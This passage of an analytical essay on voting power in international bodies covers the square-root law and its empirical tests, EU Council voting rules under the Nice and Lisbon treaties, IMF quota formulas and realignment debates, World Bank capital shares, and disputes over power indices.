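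Kurz and colleagues call this result fragile, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose opinions within each country follow a bell curve and the countries' average opinions also differ, with a standard deviation only 1 per cent of that within a country. The large country's advantage per vote then falls from a factor of three to less than 1 per cent, so its weight must be almost proportional to its population.

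Other standards are based on how much citizens benefit from decisions, not how often they determine them. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) find that the rule with the highest total expected benefit combines a weight for each district with a threshold for changing the status quo. The weights depend on population and on how correlated people's preferences are.

Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens compared maximizing this total with a second aim, giving every citizen the same expected benefit. According to Petróczy, they found in 2007 that square-root weights serve both aims best when citizens of the same country have uncorrelated interests. If all citizens of a country have the same interests, maximizing the total requires weights proportional to population. Giving every citizen the same expected benefit then requires equal weights for all countries, because a citizen of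 Malta gets their way as often as a citizen of Germany only if the two countries have the same power.

Equal weights can also be defended without using probabilities. If the members of a body are sovereign states and membership carries the right to a vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly, population is irrelevant. Evidence about voting behaviour cannot settle the choice between this standard and the others.

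### Degressive proportionality

Many institutions fall between equality and proportionality. Under degressive proportionality, larger populations have more votes but fewer votes per person. The European Parliament's 2007 definition of the principle for its own seats requires that a member from a more populous state represent more citizens than a member from a less populous one, and that no state have more seats than a more populous state. Taken literally, this definition is loose enough to allow every state the same number of seats.

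Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Apportionment*, offer a justification that does not require citizens' opinions to be independent. They assume that the more often citizens get their way, the less they value each additional favourable decision. A small loss for people who nearly always win can then matter less than an equal gain for people who often lose.

Suppose one country has 9 million people and four others have 2 million each, and each country is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. With proportional votes and a simple majority, the large country decides everything. Its citizens always get their way, and everyone else does half the time, by chance. Now give the large country three votes and each small one a single vote, and require four votes to pass a proposal. The large country loses only when all four others oppose it, which happens one time in 16.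 Its citizens' success rate falls from 100 to about 94 per cent, and everyone else's rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

If satisfaction rises linearly with the success rate, the change lowers total satisfaction, because 9 million people each lose as much as each of the other 8 million gains. If satisfaction follows the square root of the success rate, each citizen of the large country loses 0.032 units and each of the others gains 0.043, so the total rises.

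The argument depends on this curve, which Koriyama and colleagues borrow from economics. Diminishing returns to income are a standard assumption there, but winning votes may not resemble earning money. A minority that loses a single vote on a matter vital to it may suffer more than one that loses many minor votes. The argument also does not single out the square root, since the best weights depend on how quickly additional successes lose their value.

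### Whether real elections follow the law

The coin model makes a prediction that election results can test. Percentage margins should shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with 100 times as many voters should have results ten times as close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this with state results from US presidential elections between 1960 and 2000. They fitted a curve of the form

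margin = c × nᵅ

where n is the number of voters and c is a constant. The coin model predicts an exponent α of −0.5, and margins that do not depend on size would give 0. The best fit was −0.16. With this exponent, 100 times as many voters cut the typical margin by about half, compared with nine tenths under the coin model.

The exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5 in every repeat of the test, which covered US House elections from 1896 to 1992, US Senate elections from 1988 to 1996, elections to both chambers of state legislatures from 1984 to 1990, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In a forecasting model for US presidential elections between 1952 and 1992, a voter's chance of being decisive also hardly varied with the size of the state. It was slightly higher in the smallest states because each has at least three electors.

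A simulation shows why the coin model fails. Gelman and colleagues took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, shifted the results so that the national vote was tied, and assigned the districts at random to artificial states. This removed every national, regional and state-wide swing in opinion, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the square-root law requires. Real states do not fit the law, because a recession or a scandal moves millions of voters in the same direction. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its result was not much easier to predict.

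Taken together, their data suggest that margins shrink with roughly the 0.1 power of the number of voters. The chance that one vote is decisive then falls with the 0.9 power, so fair weights grow with the 0.9 power of population. Countries of 1, 4 and 9 million people would get weights of about 1, 3.5 and 7.2. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this exponent and conclude that proportional weights, which are simpler to explain, are basically fair.

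This is strong evidence against the coin model for elections, but less direct evidence about the Council, which votes on particular laws rather than on which party governs. National opinion on fishing quotas may be less uniform than a swing against an unpopular government. Even so, the square-root law requires opinion in every country to be almost evenly divided on nearly every proposal, which seems very unlikely.

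### The case for ignoring current opinions

Defenders of the Penrose approach reply that a constitution should not depend on how people currently vote. Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that every voter has the right to vote either way, so a measure of constitutional rights should count every possible combination of votes once. Koriyama and colleagues defend a similar assumption about countries. They argue that large states oppose small ones on some issues and rich states oppose poor ones on others, and that a constitution's designers may prefer on principle to ignore current alliances.

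Gelman and colleagues accept much of this. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electors because its voters are far from the national median. But they distinguish treating all voters alike from treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every citizen the same chance of voting yes and still assume that people from the same country tend to agree.

This answer seems right. The a priori principle is a good reason to ignore which party Utah prefers, but a designer can still account for the fact that people in the same state or country often vote alike, because knowing this doesn't require knowing anyone's opinions. The coin model is itself an assumption about behaviour, since it sets the correlation between votes to exactly zero. The unsettled question is how much correlation to assume for a union whose members and issues will change.

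### One allocation against four yardsticks

The Treaty of Nice gave Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom 29 votes each in the Council, Spain and Poland 27 each, and the other members between 3 and 14. Kurz and colleagues find that the votes grow roughly with population to the power of 0.48, which is very close to the square root. The table below compares the votes of the 27 members with four benchmarks, based on populations at the start of 2003. The total gap uses the same formula as MAL.

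| Yardstick | Germany's yardstick share (%) | Malta's yardstick share (%) | Total gap (%) | Maximal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17.0 | 0.08 | 21 | 12 |
| 0.9 power of population | 15.5 | 0.13 | 17 | 8 |
| Square root of population | 9.5 | 0.66 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Equal states | 3.7 | 3.7 | 27 | 4.3 |

Germany had 8.4 per cent of the votes and Malta 0.9 per cent. Matching the square-root yardstick would mean moving only a twentieth of the votes between members, while matching population would mean moving more than a fifth and matching equality more than a quarter. Germany has too few votes by the first three yardsticks, but more than twice as many as it should have by the last, equality.

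The Nice voting weights match the square root of population well, but voting power matches it less closely, because the high threshold gave Germany a smaller share of the power than of the votes, leaving it further below its square-root share. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, looked for thresholds that would bring the Nice and Lisbon rules closer to the square-root law, but found that both remained far from it even at the best threshold.

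Sweden pressed for square-root weights during the treaty negotiations of 2000, according to VoxEU. Słomczyński and Życzkowski, who taught at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, combined such weights with the threshold they found best, about 61.5 per cent for 27 members. Journalists named the proposal the Jagiellonian Compromise. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains that the compromise gives the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice but less than the Treaty of Lisbon.

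Poland's leaders argued for square-root weights in the Lisbon negotiations. Kurz and colleagues cite this as a case of politicians using Penrose's idea when it suited their interests. Square-root weights would have given Poland 68 per cent of Germany's weight, whereas weights based on population gave it 46 per cent. A self-interested motive does not make the standard wrong, but it is a reason to choose a standard before working out who gains from it.

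The governments adopted a double majority instead. Under the Lisbon rule, a proposal normally needs support from 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. It also passes if fewer than four states object, even if the population condition fails. Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues calculate in *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) that with 28 members this last provision changed the result for only ten coalitions.

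The Lisbon rule counts each state equally in one condition and by population in the other, so a state's power is roughly a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with population. Compared with a square-root rule, such a mixture tends to favour the largest and smallest states over medium-sized ones.

### What still drifts under the Lisbon rule

The Treaty of Nice fixed each state's votes, but the Council now updates the population figures regularly, so the weights in the population condition barely drift from actual population.

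Power can still shift because the thresholds are fixed. Suppose three countries have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a union's population and need 65 per cent to pass a proposal. The largest can pass one with either of the other two, so the smallest has 20 per cent of the swings. If the populations become 46, 36 and 18 per cent, and the weights change with them, the largest and smallest together have only 64 per cent, so the smallest loses all its power after its share has fallen by two percentage points. In a union of 27 countries the changes would usually be much smaller, since each country belongs to many more coalitions.

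The condition that counts states gives Germany and Malta one vote each however their populations change, so their weights drift only when measured against population, as in the US Senate. The required number of objecting states is also fixed, at four, but its effect depends on the number of members and the share of the population living in the three largest.

Changes in membership can have larger effects because the number of states required must be a whole number. The 55 per cent requirement meant 16 states when there were 28 members, and 15 after the United Kingdom left. Kirsch and colleagues find that Poland's share of the power rose by more than 28 per cent as a result, while Malta's fell by more than 4 per cent, even though Malta's share of the votes rose in both conditions. The seven or eight smallest states lost power on the normalised Banzhaf index (the paper gives both numbers).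 Had the requirement stayed at 16 states, the small countries would have gained power and the large ones lost it.

If one more country left the EU, a qualified majority in the Council would still require 15 member states, since 55 per cent of 26 is 14.3, which rounds up to 15. Under the Jagiellonian Compromise, which recalculates its threshold from the members' populations, all the remaining states would have gained power from Brexit in nearly the same proportion.

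## Measuring IMF votes against economic size

Since 2008 IMF staff have used a single formula to calculate each member's quota share from data on output, international payments and reserves. Governments do not have to adopt the calculated shares, and they have often agreed on different ones. Out-of-lineness is a member's calculated quota share minus its actual share, so a positive figure means the member's quota is smaller than the formula would give it.

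### From quotas to votes

Each IMF member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. The SDR is a reserve asset that the IMF created and uses as its unit of account. According to Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs*, the United States has a quota of SDR 82,994.2 million, which gives it 829,942 votes. About 1,450 basic votes bring its total to roughly 831,400, or 16.5 per cent of all votes. Tuvalu gets 25 votes from its quota of SDR 2.5 million, so basic votes make up about 98 per cent of its total.

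Basic votes have also changed as a share of all votes. The IMF's founders gave each member 250. According to *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), these made up 11.3 per cent of all votes at the start and about 16 per cent in the late 1950s, after new members had joined. Quotas then grew while the 250 stayed the same, and by 2008 basic votes had shrunk to 2 per cent of the total. A reform that year replaced the fixed number with a fixed share, 5.502 per cent of all votes, which members divide equally and which no longer shrinks as quotas grow.

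A member's vote share is therefore about 94.5 per cent of its quota share, plus 0.03 percentage points. This lowers the American share from 17.4 per cent of quotas to 16.5 per cent of votes, and raises Namibia's from 0.04 to 0.07 per cent. The comparisons below use quota shares because the formula applies to quotas. Converting both the actual and the yardstick shares into votes would make every gap about 5 per cent smaller.

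### The 2008 formula

The formula has four variables, each measured as a member's share of the total for all members:

calculated quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)⁰·⁹⁵

Staff then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. G20 Brazil's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a briefing note for the Group of 20 major economies, gives the same weights and exponent.

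- GDP is a three-year average, with 60 per cent of the weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40 per cent on GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices between countries.
- Openness is a five-year average of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers.
- Variability measures how far current receipts and net capital flows fluctuate around their trend over 13 years. Its purpose was to indicate how likely a country was to need an IMF loan.
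- Reserves are a 12-month average of official holdings of foreign exchange, gold and claims on the IMF.

China had 18.3 per cent of world GDP at market rates and 19.1 per cent at PPP, which gave it a blended share of 18.6 per cent. GDP has a weight of 50 per cent in the formula, so this contributed 9.3 percentage points. China also held 26.4 per cent of the world's reserves, but reserves have a weight of only 5 per cent, so they added 1.3 points. After openness and variability were added and the exponent was applied, China's calculated quota share was 14.6 per cent, well below its share of GDP by either measure.

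The exponent, which the IMF calls the compression factor, narrows the differences between large and small members. If one member's combined share is 100 times another's, its calculated quota share is only about 79 times as large (100⁰·⁹⁵). A lower exponent compresses the shares further. G20 Brazil notes that this would help every country with less than an equal share, which is 0.52 per cent. It would also help many countries with more than that. Colodenco and colleagues cite IMF calculations in which the present exponent lowers the shares of only the eight largest members and raises all the others.

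### Six members against three yardsticks

The table compares the actual quota shares of six members with their calculated shares and their shares of world GDP. Each figure in brackets is the calculated or GDP share minus the actual quota share, in percentage points.

| | Actual quota share (%) | Calculated quota share (%) | Share of GDP at market rates (%) | Share of GDP at PPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
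| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 (−2.65) | 26.4 (+9.0) | 14.9 (−2.5) |
| China | 6.40 | 14.61 (+8.21) | 17.0 (+10.6) | 19.4 (+13.0) |
| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 (−2.13) | 3.6 (−2.9) | 3.3 (−3.2) |
| India | 2.75 | 3.64 (+0.89) | 3.5 (+0.8) | 8.2 (+5.5) |
| Germany | 5.59 | 4.29 to 5.76 (−1.30 to +0.17) | 4.2 (−1.4) | 3.1 (−2.5) |
| Luxembourg | 0.28 | 0.69 (+0.41) | 0.08 (−0.20) | 0.05 (−0.23) |

The calculated shares are based on the gaps that Colodenco and colleagues derived from the IMF's 2024 data update, which runs to 2022. The IMF (2025) has since extended the data to 2023, so the latest calculated shares will differ somewhat. The GDP shares are rounded 2024 figures from the IMF's World Economic Outlook. Germany's range is inferred from the ranking of members. Germany was not among the 15 members with the largest shortfalls, which were each at least 0.17 points, or among the three with the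 largest surpluses, which were the United States, Japan and France. The French surplus was 1.30 points.

China's quota is too small by all three yardsticks, and Japan's is too large. For the other members, the choice of yardstick matters more. The United States' share of quotas is nine percentage points below its share of world GDP at market rates, but about two and a half points above its share at PPP. India's shortfall is less than one point by the formula and more than five at PPP, because PPP adjusts for India's low prices, which raises the measured size of its economy.

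Luxembourg's quota would more than double if it followed the IMF's quota formula, but would fall by more than two thirds if it followed GDP. The country is a financial centre, and the formula counts the money that passes through it towards openness. Openness accounts for 70 per cent of its calculated quota share and GDP for only 5 per cent. Whether Luxembourg has too many or too few votes therefore depends on whether votes should follow the size of its economy or the money that crosses its borders.

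GDP shares measured at market rates also change with exchange rates. China's average share in the formula's data for 2020–2022 was 18.3 per cent, but its share for 2024 was about 17 per cent, even though its output had grown faster than the world's. A weaker exchange rate and low inflation had reduced the dollar value of that output. A measure based on market-rate GDP would record some of this decline as a narrowing of the gap between China's voting share and its economic size.

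### One figure for the whole Fund

The total gap for the IMF, calculated in the same way as the malapportionment index MAL, is the sum of all members' shortfalls against the chosen yardstick.

For the calculated quota shares, the 15 largest shortfalls add up to 13.9 percentage points, so the aggregate gap is at least that large. China accounts for 8.2 of those points. Another 41 members had shortfalls between 0.01 and 0.17 points, and the remaining members' gaps were negligible, so the aggregate is at most about 21.5 points. It is probably much closer to 13.9, because three quarters of the members had gaps of no more than 0.1 points in either direction.

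At market exchange rates, the quota shares of the United States, China and India alone fall short of their shares of world GDP by a total of about 20 percentage points. At purchasing power parity (PPP), emerging and developing economies have about 60 per cent of world GDP but 38.4 per cent of the quotas, so the aggregate gap is at least 21 or 22 points. These minimum figures are similar, but matching quotas to GDP would raise the United States' quota by about half at market rates and cut it by a seventh at PPP.

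Totals for groups of countries can also mislead. If all quotas followed the formula, the advanced economies would lose eight percentage points and the emerging and developing economies would gain them. Colodenco and colleagues give the advanced economies' loss as 7.12 points, but the figures for the groups within that total add up to 7.97. China would gain more than the emerging and developing economies combined, so the others would together lose a quarter of a point. Other Asian members would gain 2.5 points, while Latin America and the Caribbean would lose about 1.5 and sub-Saharan Africa 0.8.

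### Three reviews without a realignment

The present quota shares date from the 14th General Review of Quotas, which governments agreed in 2010. They took effect only after 26 January 2016, when an amendment reforming the Executive Board entered into force. The IMF explains that members could then pay for their quota increases.

In that reform, governments distributed only 60 per cent of the increase by the formula and the other 40 per cent by special arrangements, mostly based on GDP. G20 Brazil explains that the formula, then two years old, could not produce the shift towards emerging economies that members wanted. Under the special arrangements, emerging and developing economies closed twice as large a proportion of their gaps as advanced economies did, and the poorest members kept their shares.

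The gap between calculated and actual shares therefore already existed in 2010, so only the change since then counts as drift. Colodenco and colleagues report that the gap is now larger than before the 14th Review, so economic change has more than undone that realignment.

The 15th Review left quotas unchanged. The 16th, which ended in December 2023, raised every member's quota by 50 per cent, which leaves each member's share the same. China would still have 6.4 per cent of the quotas, and its share of the votes would not change either, because basic votes are a fixed percentage of the total. According to G20 Brazil, the increase was the first in the IMF's history without any realignment of quotas.

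The increase had not taken effect by October 2026. The International Monetary and Financial Committee, which advises the Fund's governors, had called on members to finish the process "with no further delay" (IMFC, 2025). Six months later, Fitzgerald (2026) reported that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that the US Congress would approve the increase. Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, noted that the United States had not ratified it. In May 2026 the Fund published *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF, 2026), a paper on giving members more time to consent.

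The committee met again in Bangkok in October 2026. Its statement asked members to speed up the 16th Review, according to PressAfrik's *Dette, conflits et choc de prix* (2026). The committee's chair told Reuters that all members had agreed on the wording, as reported in The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*. Neither account mentions agreement on a new formula or new shares.

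### The 17th Review and the Diriyah principles

When governments completed the 16th Review, they asked the Executive Board to develop ways of realigning quotas, including a new formula, by June 2025. Bretton Woods Project (2025) reported that the committee had postponed this work to the spring of 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles for future discussions.

The IMF (2026) published the result in April 2026 as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. Under these principles, changes in quota shares should "reduce representation gaps" by better reflecting members' positions in the world economy, and should protect the poorest members. Reviews should also avoid "excessive change" in any member's share, whether up or down. Quota formulas should guide the changes, along with any other considerations members find relevant.

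The IMFC endorsed the principles as a guide for the 17th Review. G-24 (2026), a statement by a group of developing countries, welcomed them as a milestone and called for timely and meaningful progress.

The principles don't specify how to measure a representation gap, how large a change is excessive, or when gaps should close. For example, if the limit were one percentage point per review, closing China's present gap of 8.2 points would take nine reviews. The IMF must hold a review at least every five years, so nine reviews could span 40 years, and China's calculated share would keep changing during that time.

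A realignment could also go faster without taking away the American veto. Colodenco and colleagues rule out the present formula partly because a full realignment would leave the United States with 13.99 per cent of the votes, below the 15 per cent it needs to block major decisions. The IMF normally applies the formula only to newly created quotas, however. If quotas rise by a fraction x and members share the whole increase by the formula, a member's new quota share is

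(actual share + x × calculated share) / (1 + x)

and its gap shrinks to 1/(1 + x) of its former size. The table shows what would have happened if members had distributed the 50 per cent increase of the 16th Review in this way.

| Quota share (%) | Actual | After a 50% increase shared by the formula | After a full realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| China | 6.4 | 9.1 | 14.6 |
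| Poorest quarter of members | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

All gaps would have closed by a third, and the United States would have kept its veto, with about 15.7 per cent of the votes. At the present calculated shares, a single increase would have to be about 150 per cent, three times the one in the 16th Review, to bring the American share of the votes down to 15 per cent. The veto is therefore an obstacle to a full realignment under this formula, but the United States could accept a substantial partial realignment without losing its veto.

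### Openness and variability

The main objection to openness is that it measures gross flows. Suppose a factory imports parts for 100 and exports the finished product for 120. It adds 20 to GDP but 220 to the flows that count as openness, and the parts may already have been counted several times in other countries. Openness also includes trade within a currency union, even though this resembles trade between regions of one country. Ten members have 54 per cent of total openness, and all except China are high-income economies.

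Supporters of openness reply that the IMF exists to keep international payments working, so members that depend more on them should have more say. Some also argue that trade within a currency union is a sign of successful economic integration. G20 Brazil, although critical of openness, reports that the measure has enough support among members to stay in the formula. One proposed compromise is to cap openness in relation to GDP. This would seem to address the worst cases, such as Luxembourg, while keeping openness in the formula, but it has not won consensus either.

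The case for variability is weaker. It was meant to indicate which members might need loans, but IMF studies in 2013 and 2014 found no evidence that it did. It also largely duplicates openness. Colodenco and colleagues found that a straight-line relationship between the two variables explained about 94 per cent of the variation. Variability accounts for 87 per cent of Iceland's calculated quota share.

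Removing variability from the IMF's quota formula would not help most emerging economies. For 77 per cent of emerging and developing countries, variability makes up a larger part of the calculated share than its 15 per cent weight implies. Advanced economies hold just over half of total variability, but China has relatively little, so it would gain most if the weight moved to GDP. In simulations by Colodenco and colleagues, removing variability alone gave China more than 15 per cent of the votes, enough for a veto.

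### Which GDP to use, and whether to count contributions

Emerging economies generally want GDP at PPP to count for more. They argue that market exchange rates understate the output of poorer countries, where haircuts, rents and other things not traded internationally are cheap. The IMF uses PPP weights when it estimates global growth. At a meeting in Rio de Janeiro, finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for a formula based on economic output and purchasing power, according to TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*.

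The case for using market exchange rates is that members pay their quotas and borrow at those rates. A country's ability to supply dollars or euros in a crisis depends on the market value of its income, even if that income buys more at home.

Measuring GDP at PPP would help some developing regions much more than others. It roughly doubles the GDP share of emerging Asia excluding China, mainly because of India and Indonesia. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Middle East and Central Asia already have quota shares larger than their shares of world GDP, even at PPP, so basing quotas entirely on GDP at PPP would reduce each region's combined voting share.

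Some members would add a variable for voluntary financial contributions, such as loans to the IMF or gifts to its funds for poor countries. They argue that members who support the institution beyond their obligations should have more influence over how it uses the money. The Diriyah principles leave room for this by stating that representation entails both rights and responsibilities. Rediff's *BRICS finance chiefs push for greater emerging market representation in IMF* (2026) reports that BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors rejected the idea in September 2026, saying that voluntary contributions should not affect quotas, representation or votes. If they did, a country that cannot afford to contribute more would lose votes to one that can.

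Much of this dispute arises because one quota has four functions. It determines how much a member must contribute, how many votes it has, how much it can borrow and how much it receives when the IMF issues new SDRs. GDP at market rates suits contributions and an indicator of vulnerability suits borrowing, but no single number is likely to suit all four functions. Colodenco and colleagues suggest separating votes from access to loans, which would let governments choose a measure for votes without also deciding how much each member can borrow.

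A formula also cannot be a fully independent measure if governments choose it for its results. In 1944 negotiators selected the variables and weights to reproduce shares that the major economies had already agreed, and one of the four official principles for the present formula is that its results should be broadly acceptable to members. Colodenco and colleagues also chose their proposals partly for their results. They tested 17 alternatives, discarded those that would remove the United States' or the euro area's veto or give China one, and strengthened the compression partly to limit China's share.

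Both of their preferred formulas give GDP a weight of 85 per cent, with the remaining 15 per cent going to variability in one and openness in the other. Both also drop reserves and lower the exponent to about 0.90. These may be sensible bargaining proposals, but a small gap under either would partly reflect what negotiators were willing to accept. The most robust finding is the increase in China's voting share, which more than doubled in all 17 alternatives.

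A new formula would also change every member's out-of-lineness on the day governments adopted it, even if no economy had grown or shrunk. To measure drift across that date, staff would have to apply the same formula to the earlier and later data, and report the effect of the new formula separately.

### Protecting the poorest members

Nearly all sides support protecting the poorest members' quota shares, although the present formula would reduce them. The poorest quarter of members by GDP per person has 3.44 per cent of the quotas and a calculated share of 2.85 per cent. Keeping these countries at their present share would require the other members to give up 0.59 percentage points if all quotas were realigned with the formula, or 0.2 points if quotas rose by 50 per cent and the formula applied only to the increase.

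Members still disagree about which countries to protect. The 14th Review protected only some of the countries eligible for the IMF's low-interest loans to poor members, and G20 Brazil reports growing support for including all of them. Members have no consensus on adding small developing states that are vulnerable to shocks but not among the poorest.

Protection keeps some quotas above the yardstick by design. An aggregate gap that includes every departure from the formula would therefore never fall to zero, even if members carried out their agreement perfectly. Staff could avoid this by including the protection in the yardstick shares and reducing the other members' shares to offset it.

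Raising basic votes would increase small members' voting shares without changing any quota. Colodenco and colleagues find that it would benefit the vast majority of developing countries but reduce China's voting share, because basic votes are divided equally among members and China has far more than an equal share of the quotas. It would therefore widen the gap between China's voting share and its economic size, already the largest in the Fund, unless China's quota rose at the same time.

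### The World Bank's formula and pre-emptive rights

Like the IMF, the World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), bases members' votes mostly on a financial stake, in this case their shares in its capital. The formula its shareholders agreed in 2016 is simpler than the IMF's and leaves out openness, variability and reserves. It gives GDP a weight of 80 per cent, with the same 60:40 mix of market rates and PPP. The other 20 per cent rewards voluntary contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The BRICS countries want to keep voluntary contributions out of IMF quotas.

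China has the largest quota shortfall at the IMF. At the World Bank, it holds about 6 per cent of the shares, less than half of what the formula gives, according to The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply*. It became the fifth-largest donor to IDA after pledging US$1.5 billion in the last funding round. American and other Western officials have resisted giving China more votes at either institution. They argue that members have not reached a consensus on realignment and that China lacks transparency.

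The Bank's founding treaty adds a further obstacle. When the IBRD increases its capital, each member has the right to buy new shares in proportion to the shares it already holds. Company lawyers call this a pre-emptive right, which lets shareholders avoid dilution.

Suppose a bank with 100 shares issues 20 more, and each member has the right to buy new shares in proportion to its current holding. One member holds six shares but should have 12 per cent of the total under the formula. If every member uses its right in full, this member can buy only 1.2 of the new shares and stays at 6 per cent. To reach 12 per cent of the 120 shares, it would need to buy 8.4, so over-represented members would have to give up 7.2 of the new shares they were entitled to buy.

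IMF members have no such right to a proportionate part of every increase. A member must consent to any change in its own quota, but its share falls when others receive more. The main barrier at the IMF is the 85 per cent majority needed to change quotas, which can be reached without the agreement of every over-represented member.

According to the World Bank's *United States* page, the United States had 16.05 per cent of the IBRD's votes on 1 April 2026, close to its share at the IMF. It had 9.56 per cent at IDA, which has its own voting rules.

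## Whether power indices capture actual influence

At a 50 per cent threshold, the United States has 23 per cent of the power in the IMF's Board of Governors on the normalised Banzhaf index. This figure depends only on the members' voting weights and the threshold, so it would be the same whether the United States agreed with every other member or with none. Critics argue that such figures therefore reveal little about who gets what. Defenders reply that the indices measure the power a voting rule gives members, not how members use it.

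### Preferences, proposals and the status quo

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, imagine a council of seven governments with one vote each, where a proposal needs five votes. The usual indices give each government a seventh of the power. Garrett and Tsebelis then place the governments on a line, numbered 1 to 7, from the one that wants the least European integration to the one that wants the most.

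Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 have enough votes to pass a proposal, but they would never be the only ones to support it, because any change that all five prefer to the status quo also appeals to government 5. If only coalitions without such gaps can form, three of the 21 possible five-member coalitions remain: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. If power is measured by how often each government belongs to one of these coalitions, governments 1 and 7 each have a fifteenth of the power, governments 2 and 6 each have two fifteenths, and governments 3, 4 and 5 each have a fifth.

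In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) object that if supporters must be neighbours, opponents must be too. Governments that vote for whichever is closer, the proposal or the status quo, always split at a single point on the line. Governments 1 and 7 therefore cannot both oppose a proposal that everyone between them supports, which rules out the coalition of 2 to 6. Repeating the count with the other two coalitions gives a tenth of the power to each of the four outer governments and a fifth to each of the middle three. The centre still has more power than the extremes, but its advantage shrinks from 3:1 to 2:1.

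Outcomes also depend on who makes the proposal and where the status quo is. Suppose the status quo is at government 1's position, and the European Commission, which wants more integration than any government, makes a proposal that the governments can amend only unanimously. The Commission needs the support of government 3, which is two steps from the status quo and so will accept any policy less than two steps beyond its own position. The Commission can therefore get a policy just short of government 5's position. If government 3 made the proposal, it would choose its own position instead. If the status quo were at government 2's position, the Commission could get only a policy just short of government 4's. The governments have equal votes and equal power indices in all three cases.

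In 1989 the European Parliament used a similar advantage to tighten exhaust standards for small cars. It threatened to reject the legislation unless the Commission accepted its stricter limits. Once the Commission had accepted them, the Council could change the text only unanimously, and at least three governments supported it. A reluctant majority adopted the text because losing the law would have left carmakers with a divided market.

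Garrett and Tsebelis conclude that power indices overstate the influence of governments with extreme preferences and understate that of governments near the centre. In 1995 Germany and the United Kingdom each had ten of the Council's 87 votes, so they had identical power indices, although the United Kingdom was often isolated on integration.

### The case for measuring the rule alone

Felsenthal and Machover agree that a priori indices ignore preferences, and say that the indices should do so. Britain and Spain may be at opposite extremes on fishing but close together on another issue, and a change of government can alter a country's position on both. Treaty drafters need to know how much power a voting rule would give each member before they know who will be in office. Researchers studying actual power can add preferences and compare the result with the a priori figure.

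This seems a good defence of the indices as a tool for designing rules. It also limits their use, because a member's index alone cannot show that the member got its way last year.

Their answer on procedure is less complete. They point out that a composite voting game can combine several bodies, such as the Commission, the Council and the Parliament. An index calculated for such a game can capture a veto, but not the advantage of making the proposal. Suppose a proposal needs the Commission's approval and the votes of five of the seven governments. The Commission then has 29 swings and each government has 15, so the Commission has about 22 per cent of the power and each government about 11 per cent. These figures are the same whether the Commission writes the proposal or approves one that somebody else has written.

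Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, add that attempts to build preferences into the indices have produced unstable and misleading results. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, published the same year, they also question using indices to design rules. Researchers who know nothing about future votes usually assume that all possibilities are equally likely, but their results then depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

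The two main power indices make different assumptions about how members vote. The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik index treats all numbers of yes votes as equally likely. Three voters would therefore be unanimous a quarter of the time under the first and half the time under the second. Even when members' preferences are ignored, a member's calculated power can depend on which assumption is used.

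### Influence over outcomes or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover trace much of the dispute to two meanings of power. I-power is a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. The result, such as a pollution law, affects everyone, however they voted. P-power is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize, such as cabinet posts, that the winners divide among themselves. P-power requires bargaining and binding agreements, so it makes no sense under a secret ballot, where nobody knows who voted with the winning side. Felsenthal and Machover regard the absolute Banzhaf index as a measure of I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of P-power.

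The distinction matters when members consider merging their votes. Lane and Mæland calculated that four Mediterranean members of the 15-member Council had about 32 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index, but would have only 24.7 per cent if they always voted as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would form a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover reply that this would be a good objection if the figures were shares of a prize. For I-power, the relevant measure is the absolute index, on which the bloc would score 0.355, compared with a total of 0.325 for the four countries separately. They warn that even this comparison means little, because the separate figures are probabilities of overlapping events.

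Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal together had 28 of the 87 votes. A proposal needed 62, and the other members had only 59, so the four could have vetoed any proposal by voting as a bloc, even though the bloc's share of the swings would have been smaller.

Holler (2001) disputes this classification in a reply also called *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*. He argues that the public good index, which he devised and which Felsenthal and Machover had called incoherent, measures I-power. He also defends random orders of arrival, the usual basis of the Shapley–Shubik index, as a way to represent preferences that are not yet known.

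### Blocs agreed in advance

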